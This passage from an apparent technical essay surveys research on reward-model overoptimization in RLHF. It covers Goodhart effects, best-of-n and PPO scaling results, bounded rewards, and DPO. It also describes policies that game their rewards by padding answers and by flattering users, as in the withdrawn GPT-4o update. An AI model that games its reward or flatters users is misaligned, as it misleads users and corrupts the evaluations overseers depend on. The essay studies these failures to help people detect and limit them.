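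The proof has a gap because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the strength of optimization. The conclusion still holds if quality has at most one peak, or at most one trough, as the proxy score increases. A single peak is plausible when the reward model ranks ordinary responses well and fails only at the top of its range, but less plausible when it has several unrelated weaknesses at different score levels.

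Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for telling the shapes apart. If quality rises with the proxy score among the lowest-scoring responses and falls among the highest-scoring, the rule predicts improvement followed by decline. This is not enough, because in both versions of the three-response example quality rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.4 as the score increases, yet only the version with the rare hack has an early gain. The rule describes a process that begins with the lowest-scoring responses, whereas training begins at the reference model, which may already be past the peak. In the 30% version, the peak is at about *t* = −3, which a developer could reach only by training the policy to lower its reward. The covariance at the reference model gives the correct direction in both versions.

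Best-of-*n* obeys a similar condition, but it depends only on how responses rank. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in average quality is

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(u,\; U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

where *U* is the fraction of reference-model responses that score no higher than the one in question. With the 2% hack, best-of-4 raises quality to 0.844, which is higher than the exponential reweighting ever reaches. Best-of-*n* takes no account of how far the hack outscores the good response, only that it does. A large enough *n* still finds the hack, and with 100 samples quality is down to 0.466.

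Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and built a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Quality under best-of-*n* rose and then fell as *n* grew. With errors in only the top 5% of responses, choosing the right strength of selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. They chose the strength by finding where a covariance-like quantity crosses zero, which requires a sample of responses scored by both the proxy and a trusted judge. Because they designed the proxy's errors themselves, the experiment shows that a small fault is enough to cause a decline, but not how often reward models have such a fault.

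### Rare responses with enormous scores

In these examples, a small *t* means a small change in the policy and a small change in reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small change in the policy can instead produce a large change in reward if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that extremely large errors are rare but still matter. Formally, the probability of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows.

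Suppose the probability that a reference-model response scores above *x* is 1/*x*². One response in a trillion then scores above a million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 tries raises the average reward by at least 10, and its KL distance is only about 0.00015. Targeting even rarer and higher-scoring responses achieves the same gain with a smaller KL distance. If the probability were *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> instead, scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries would require a KL distance of about 10.

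Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, so small a change in the policy can hardly affect average quality. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while quality stays no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although it means that the optimization is wasted, not necessarily that quality falls. Lawrence Chan's adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000 is a finite version of the problem.

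The covariance argument doesn't apply here, because *Z*(*t*) is infinite for every positive *t*, so the reweighted policy does not exist. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but it can behave like a heavy-tailed reward over the range that training explores.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They think reward and KL distance would more likely both grow, which could still allow quality to improve. Capping the reward also rules out the problem.

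"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. It scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. With the larger model, it also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, then searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Using the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL distance and less than 0.03 to the average reward. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain overoptimization in these models, but two models from one period are weak evidence about reward models in general.

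Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound. The exponential of a sum is a product, so reweighting by *e*<sup>*t*(*u*+*e*)</sup> keeps quality and error independent. The covariance of *u* and *r* therefore equals the variance of *u* at every *t*, so by the covariance condition quality never falls.

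Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. A reward model that favors length makes errors that depend on the response, and padding can directly lower quality. In the three-response example, the reward is bounded, but the hack still ruins the policy because its large error comes with low quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the tail of the error to distinguish merely useless over-optimization from the harmful kind. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and still finds harmful over-optimization only with heavy-tailed error. It classes light-tailed error as benign, meaning that the measure and the goal become uncorrelated while the goal keeps rising. The three-response hack shows that light tails do not guarantee a benign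 outcome. A developer who finds light-tailed error in a reward model has ruled out one failure but still needs to know whether the responses it overrates are bad.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The curve over *t* compares the optima for different values of β. A developer's checkpoints come from one unfinished run with a single β, and they need not lie on that curve. They would lie on it if each update multiplied every response's probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled, with no penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent behaves differently. If a policy has one adjustable parameter (a logit) for each response, the initial rate of change of quality is

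$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^2\,\big(u(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[u]\big)\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big)$$

Squaring the probabilities gives rare responses less influence. When the hack has a probability of 22% and the other two responses have 39% each, the ideal reweighting lowers quality from the start, but gradient ascent on the same reward raises it at first. The covariance condition is therefore only approximate near the boundary. When the hack's probability is 30%, quality falls immediately in both calculations.

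A language model also can't adjust each response separately, because all its responses depend on the same weights. An update that favours one padded answer therefore tends to favour padding on other prompts, including prompts where the reward model would have penalised it. Shapira and colleagues describe PPO as an approximation to the ideal, designed to come close to it near convergence if the model is flexible enough. The formula for best-of-*n*, by contrast, describes exactly what the sampling procedure does.

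Sampling limits what training can find. The ideal reweighting acts on every possible response, but an RL algorithm learns only from the responses it samples. In the four-response example, a million samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include the one-in-a-trillion response, so quality might never rise a second time. For the same reason, a policy may not learn an exploit that it almost never samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes what a policy can represent from what a particular optimizer discovers, and notes that weight updates can make previously inaccessible behaviour accessible. For example, a policy that learns to write slightly longer answers begins to sample much longer ones. The exploit may then appear abruptly, well after quality would have started to fall under the ideal reweighting.

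Bad updates can still lower quality when the covariance is positive. The derivation assumes exact expected rewards and infinitesimal changes in *t*, while real updates take finite steps based on noisy estimates from a batch of samples. A step that is too large can damage the policy even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

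## What have controlled training runs measured?

In theory, quality can rise first, fall from the start, or change direction several times, so only real training runs can show which patterns are common. The earliest evidence came from people reading the models' outputs.

### Early results from human readers

Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarisation policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted further gains, and under the heaviest optimization its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The misspelt summaries about people who "stubbornly" refuse things came from the most heavily optimized policies. This is direct evidence that quality, as judged by people, rose and then fell, but it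 comes from one task and one reward model.

InstructGPT, two years later, was the best-known success. Labellers preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The earlier comparison with the supervised baseline is better evidence for RL. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated finished models, so their results show that a good checkpoint existed, but not how much longer training could have continued before quality fell.

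Tracing the whole curve with human judgements takes a great many labels, because the differences between neighbouring checkpoints are small.

### A reward model in place of people

To avoid the cost of collecting human preferences, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-*n*, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

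They set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero and described how it changed with *d*, the square root of the KL distance:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty weight. Both α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets the size of the early gain and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy overcome it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

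Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-*n*, α − 2β*d* = 0, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For RL, α − β log *d* − β = 0, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4 for both methods, the formulas give these values:

| | Best-of-*n* | RL |
|---|---|---|
| *d* at the peak | 1.25 | 4.5 |
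| KL distance at the peak | 1.6 | 20 |
| Gain at the peak | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| *d* where the gain is gone | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| KL distance where the gain is gone | 6.3 | 148 |

In this example, best-of-*n* quality peaks at about 12 samples and returns to its starting level at about 1,400. The coefficients are illustrative, so the larger RL gain in the table is not an experimental result, but PPO also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-*n* in the actual experiments.

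The formulas also show how much gain is lost by stopping late. An RL run that goes *k* times as far as its peak, measured in *d*, keeps a fraction *k*(1 − log *k*) of its best gain, whatever α and β are. It keeps 61% at twice the peak distance and loses all of it at *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Best-of-*n* loses all its gain sooner, at twice the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of RL training steps, which makes *d* roughly proportional to steps. If the RL formula held throughout, an RL run that peaked at step 1,000 would remain better than its starting model until about step 2,700.

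Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula based on results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then successfully used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

### What made the gain larger or smaller

Larger proxy reward models allowed more useful optimization. For RL, one value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the KL distance at the peak, a small change in β can move the peak a lot. In the illustrative case, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises that distance from 20 to 41.

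With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance, and optimizing them produced very little improvement in gold score. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not. Gao and colleagues also excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed close to chance and did not follow the trend. Their smooth curves therefore describe reward models that had learned something about the gold model's preferences. A developer with a much worse reward model can't assume it will produce the same early gain.

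The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy because it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same KL distance, which is surprising if one expects a more capable policy to find exploits sooner. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Its top choice among 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold model scored this at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model is consistent and inexpensive, but it is also a reward model and makes errors. The experiment therefore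 measures how well a small reward model substitutes for a larger one, and doesn't capture failures that both share.

### A good fit does not prove an early gain

The RL formula predicts an initial rise for every run, regardless of the data. Its slope is α − β − β log *d*. As *d* approaches zero, −log *d* grows without limit, so the slope is positive near the start for any positive β, even when α is negative.

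With α = −1 and β = 0.4, for instance, the formula predicts a peak gain of 0.012 at a KL distance of 0.0009, followed by a steady fall. No ordinary evaluation would detect an improvement that small and brief. A run that got worse from its first measured checkpoint could fit this curve well, and someone who looked only at the formula would conclude that the run had improved first.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The covariance condition gives a finite slope there. They tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which fixes the problem, but the new formula predicted scores at larger distances substantially worse. The best-of-*n* formula doesn't have this defect, because it falls from the start when α is negative. So the evidence for an early gain is the measured gold scores, which rose before they fell, not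 the quality of the fit.

Best-of-*n* can also stop helping much sooner than in those experiments. *APLOT* (2025) tested several reward models on responses from Qwen 2.5 models, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. With some of these reward models, the gold score levelled off or declined once the KL distance passed 2, or about 19 samples. The paper's own reward model kept improving results over the whole range, so the limit depended on the reward model.

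### One recipe, four language models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four language models on the same public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. Each had its own supervised starting model and its own reward model. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each policy's responses to 256 test prompts with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no change. With PPO and an unmodified reward, the results differed widely:

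| Model | Policy learning rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Win rate declined gradually after about 10,000 steps |
| Gemma2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Reward hacking from about 1,500 steps, then collapse after about 2,600, with win rate falling to zero |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Reward hacking from about 1,600 steps, then collapse from about 2,500 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Gradual improvement with no evident collapse |

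These "steps" appear to count training examples rather than policy updates, so they are not comparable with Karpathy's few hundred or few thousand steps. The larger Gemma model failed sooner than the smaller one, and at a lower learning rate. Because the learning rates differ, the table doesn't show that the larger model is six or seven times as fragile.

Llama and Qwen make a better comparison because both runs used the same learning rates and lasted a tenth of a pass through the data, or about 4,300 examples. Llama collapsed, while Qwen kept improving. Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive. Qwen may also have had a better reward model, since each reward model started from the same base model as its policy. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

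The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". The Qwen run shows that a developer can complete an ordinary, useful training run with a fixed reward model and see no damage. But the run was short and might have failed if it had continued, so it doesn't refute the survey's claim.

In the Gemma2-9B and Llama runs, the proxy reward first rose while the win rate fell, as in overoptimization, and then both fell sharply. Someone who inspected only the final checkpoint would see the collapse but miss the earlier decline in win rate.

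### Bounding the reward

Fu and colleagues propose replacing the reward model's score with a bounded one. For each prompt, they sample a response from the reference model and compute

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reward in Preference as Reward (PAR) is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, as estimated from the reward model's scores. It starts at about 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. Scoring one point above the reference instead of matching it raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.73, but increasing the lead from five points to six adds only 0.004, so training does little to push the policy toward responses with extreme scores.

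Bounding the reward also helps the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make this prediction hard, and a poor critic leads to erratic policy updates. Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the value they give for PPO, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain the benefit. The critic losses they measured are better evidence, because they were smaller and steadier with PAR.

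One set of experiments trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset, using nine variants of PPO and its reward. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on the unmodified reward beat its starting model in only 0.1% of comparisons, after an adjustment for length. Four of the attempted remedies for reward hacking did no better. PAR scored 70.8%, and its closest competitor, which rescaled rewards between the lowest and highest seen so far, scored 67.0%. During a second pass, the competitor's win rate declined, while PAR's remained high.

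PAR's success depends on more than bounding the reward. One of the failed remedies clipped each reward to within one standard deviation of a running average, and its final win rate was zero. PAR also compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt, and versions without this comparison did worse.

The failed responses were often oddly fluent. One policy, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Another, trained on the helpfulness data, was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It described Caribbean beaches and hotels at length but gave no comparison.

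Fu and colleagues report that PAR had a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. It helped the last checkpoint much more. Many of the runs without PAR must therefore have produced a checkpoint nearly as good as PAR's best, then got worse as training continued. The main benefit of PAR is that it allows more time to stop training before this happens. PAR made little difference on Qwen, which did not need it.

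To check the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from the PAR run on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's response 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. This supports the measured gain in that run, but it does not test whether the judge was accurate on the runs that failed.

Fu and colleagues also trained the four models with two other RL algorithms, A2C and GRPO. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a critic. GRPO has no critic and scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Counting PPO, they tested twelve combinations of model and algorithm with the unmodified reward. Four collapsed, two had a sustained decline in win rate, two had a mild decline late in training, and four did not collapse or decline.

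Some of these declines left a usable model. Under GRPO, Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while its proxy reward kept rising. This is clear overoptimization, but even the final checkpoint was no worse than the starting model by this measure. Gemma2-9B did worse under A2C. Its proxy reward rose for 3,000 steps without a corresponding improvement in win rate, which was still about 50% when training collapsed, so stopping early would have preserved little or no gain.

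### Direct preference optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of experiment that Gleave proposed for direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO involves no sampling from the policy. It starts from the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

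Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

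Minimising the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A smaller β requires a larger change in the policy. To give a labeller's choice a probability of 73%, the policy must multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. This factor is about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

The comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which two labellers disagree about whether the first or second is better. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that writes each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that almost always writes the third response, which nobody has rated. So although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, training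 can still move probability to responses that are absent from the preference data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. It used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often the resulting summaries beat the human-written ones. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL distance from the starting model increased. Runs with small values of β generally did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of the first pass.

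The best measured checkpoint came a quarter of the way through the data, after about 180 updates at a batch size of 128. The learning rate was still increasing for the first 150 updates, so this checkpoint came soon after the learning rate reached its full value. A developer who followed the common practice of training for one full pass over the data would have missed this checkpoint.

The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed difference between its two terms, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows, which may be why IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at predicting the labelled preferences in the training data had almost no relationship with the win rate, so it gave little help in choosing a checkpoint.

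The test compares each policy with human-written summaries, not with its own starting model. A peak in the win rate therefore shows that some checkpoints were better than others and suggests an early gain, but does not measure that gain directly. Fu and colleagues did compare DPO with the starting model, and DPO won about 74% of comparisons on Llama and 77% on Qwen. So DPO can produce a clearly better model and also overoptimize.

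Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted Rafailov and colleagues' win rates about twice as well as a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in the square root of KL distance, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well as the RL formula. Only the RL formula requires an initial rise, which is another reason not to infer the early gain from a fitted curve.

### Many model sizes, few repeated runs

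*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments on creative writing. They used an online version of DPO, in which the policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training and a fixed judge model picks the better story in each pair. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, provided the gold ratings. Each main run lasted about 460 steps, with a rating every 10 steps.

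The six best configurations all reached their highest rating between steps 420 and 460, so they had barely begun to decline, if at all, when the measurements ended. Among runs with a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before deciding, larger policies peaked sooner: an 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130, a 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and two smaller policies near the end. Gao and colleagues did not find that larger policies peaked sooner, but they measured KL distance rather than steps.

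Raychev and colleagues rated the policies with Elo, the chess rating system. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies trained by judges that gave only a verdict lost an average of 60 points between their best and final checkpoints. On the usual Elo scale, the best checkpoint would beat the final one about 59% of the time. Policies trained by judges that reasoned first lost 130 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68% for the best checkpoint.

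The reasoning judges were more accurate on ordinary pairs of human-written stories but usually produced worse policies. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. As in the earlier three-response example, accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy.

A high gold rating did not always mean varied or natural writing. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge rated that checkpoint far above its starting model, but a person who read several of the stories might not. When another AI judge compared the best checkpoints from the two kinds of run, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, about half. The gold rating is therefore weak evidence about which kind of judge leads to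 better writing.

Results vary more when two studies with other kinds of reward are included. In *Rubric Dropout*, which used checklist rewards, a science run fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps, more steeply than the medical run. In the legal run from *Better Call Reward*, the correlation between proxy and true reward stayed near zero and was often negative. The covariance condition predicts little or no gain in that case, and accuracy fell between the first checkpoints.

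| Training runs | Judge of quality | Better than the start? | How long did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human labellers | Yes | Lost under heavy optimization |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | Yes, with enough preference data | Longer with larger reward models |
| Fu and colleagues: PPO, Gemma2-2B | GPT-5-nano | Apparently | Decline began after about 10,000 examples |
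| Fu and colleagues: PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama | GPT-5-nano | Apparently, but briefly | Decline began after about 1,500 examples |
| Fu and colleagues: PPO, Qwen | GPT-5-nano | Yes | To the end of a short run |
| Fu and colleagues: A2C, Gemma2-9B | GPT-5-nano | No clear gain | – |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Probably; not compared directly | Often best after a quarter of one pass |
| Raychev and colleagues | Gold judge model | Yes, in the runs with reported peaks | Peaks from step 130 to the end, near 460 |
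| *Rubric Dropout*: medical run | Separate checklist score | Yes | Peak near step 240 |
| *Better Call Reward* | Correct answers | None seen from step 15 onwards | – |

Most of these experiments show an early gain, but they don't establish how often training fails. They cover a few model families, and many of the runs share a dataset, a reward model or a starting policy. Raychev and colleagues say their results are not averaged over random seeds, and Fu and colleagues' curves appear to show one run for each combination. Repeating a run with different seeds would show whether Llama usually collapses under those settings or only did so once.

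Showing that training is reliable takes many runs. Even if twelve independent runs all produced a checkpoint better than the starting model, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 59 successes in a row to show that fewer than one run in twenty fails, and this would have to be repeated for each combination of model, reward and algorithm that a developer wanted to rely on.

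## Can a model exploit its reward while people still prefer it?

When quality rises and then falls during training, the policy can start exploiting its reward model while quality is still rising. The covariance condition applies separately to every feature of a response. Average quality rises at first if better responses tend to score higher, and average length rises at first if longer responses do. When both are true of the same reward model, the policy starts to improve and starts to pad its answers at the same update. Quality peaks later, when the growing harm from padding cancels the benefit of further improvement.

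Suppose RL corrects a real mistake in the responses to 20 prompts out of 100 and leaves the substance of the other 80 unchanged, but pads all 100. Readers always prefer the corrected responses. Padding makes the other 80 slightly worse, so careful readers choose them over the originals only 45% of the time. The policy then wins 20 + 36 = 56% of comparisons with the reference model. It counts as a reasonable policy, although 80 of its 100 responses are worse than the originals. Without the padding, it would have won 60%.

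Less careful readers might mistake padding for thoroughness and choose the padded responses 55% of the time. The win rate would then be 64%, and a developer who tested the policy with and without padding would conclude that padding helped. A win rate above 50% can therefore occur whether readers dislike the hack or are fooled by it.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They used PPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and uses upvotes in place of labellers' choices. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

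They sorted responses by length into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Responses in the same bucket are nearly the same length, so any rise in reward within a bucket must come from something other than length. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, also compared each trained model with its starting model on 500 test prompts per dataset.

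| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |
| Win rate after standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 samples, without training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

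The 2% for WebGPT is an uncertain estimate because few of the trained policy's responses were as short as the starting model's. The run with the stronger KL penalty had more overlap in length, so its 15% is a better estimate. On Stack, length explained less than half of the gain, possibly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

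$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on a response's length and is highest at a target length *L* of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on this reward with a KL penalty still beat their starting models about as often as policies trained with standard PPO did.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated annotators may favor long answers, but this bias can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave answers averaging 141 tokens, which won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training must have changed something besides length. They hypothesize that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the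 win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

This supports the existence claim, because even a very crude reward can produce a policy that beats the reference model. The target length probably helped, since the policy gained nothing by padding beyond it. But the result also means that a win over the reference model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so a gain explained by length is not necessarily reward hacking. Length is an exploit only when the extra words don't improve the answer, and the bucket method cannot identify those cases.

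The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, since always choosing the longer one would have matched 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The formula for the early gain in quality also applies to length. Under the ideal reweighting, this correlation would raise average length by about 0.7 standard deviations at a KL distance of 0.5.

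Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification by following the reward model's confidence in each comparison during training. The model learned very little besides an easy pattern, which was to favor longer answers. Its confidence stayed near zero on most comparisons. The comparisons it did learn were mainly those in which people had preferred the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were mostly cases in which they had preferred the shorter one.

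Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed effects. On WebGPT, it eliminated the correlation with length but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. So on at least one of these datasets, a larger gain was possible without the exploit. The experiments are three years old and used small models, so their percentages may not apply to current reward models.

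### Agreement with the user

Flattery is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with someone is often correct. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed the helpfulness comparisons in hh-rlhf, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They described each pair of responses by 23 features and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature changes the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. People tended to prefer the response that matched the user's beliefs when the other features were equal.

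*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses three datasets, hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore seems to depend on the topic, how open the user is to correction and how the dataset's creators collected the judgements.

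A small average bias could still matter. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models score agreement higher than correction on some prompts, and RL can make a policy more sycophantic on those prompts.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) offers evidence that this effect is often small in practice. It reports results on three sycophancy benchmarks at successive training checkpoints of three open models. Much of the sycophancy was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and on most benchmarks preference training often added little or none. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used far more data than preference training.

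Flattery in a released chatbot therefore does not prove that RL exploited a reward model. The reference model may have flattered users just as much, so comparing the policy with it would show no difference in flattery. Such a policy might be better than the reference model in every other way and still be inadequate. However, the result comes from open training recipes, and a company that trains on its own users' ratings may put much more pressure on its models to agree with users.

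### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained on such ratings for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The company blamed itself in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* for focusing on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gives more detail about training and testing.

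OpenAI combines several reward signals during RL, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

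A modest change in how the reward signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 higher. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.06 higher overall. At 45%, the flattering reply leads by the same amount. Both signals are as accurate as before, but training now increases flattery from the first update. Stopping earlier would reduce the damage, but there would be no initial period in which flattery fell. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it used.

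OpenAI's update did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test with a small share of users. But such A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of feedback to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, adding their ratings to the reward makes the model more flattering and also makes its test results look better, even when the test uses new users.

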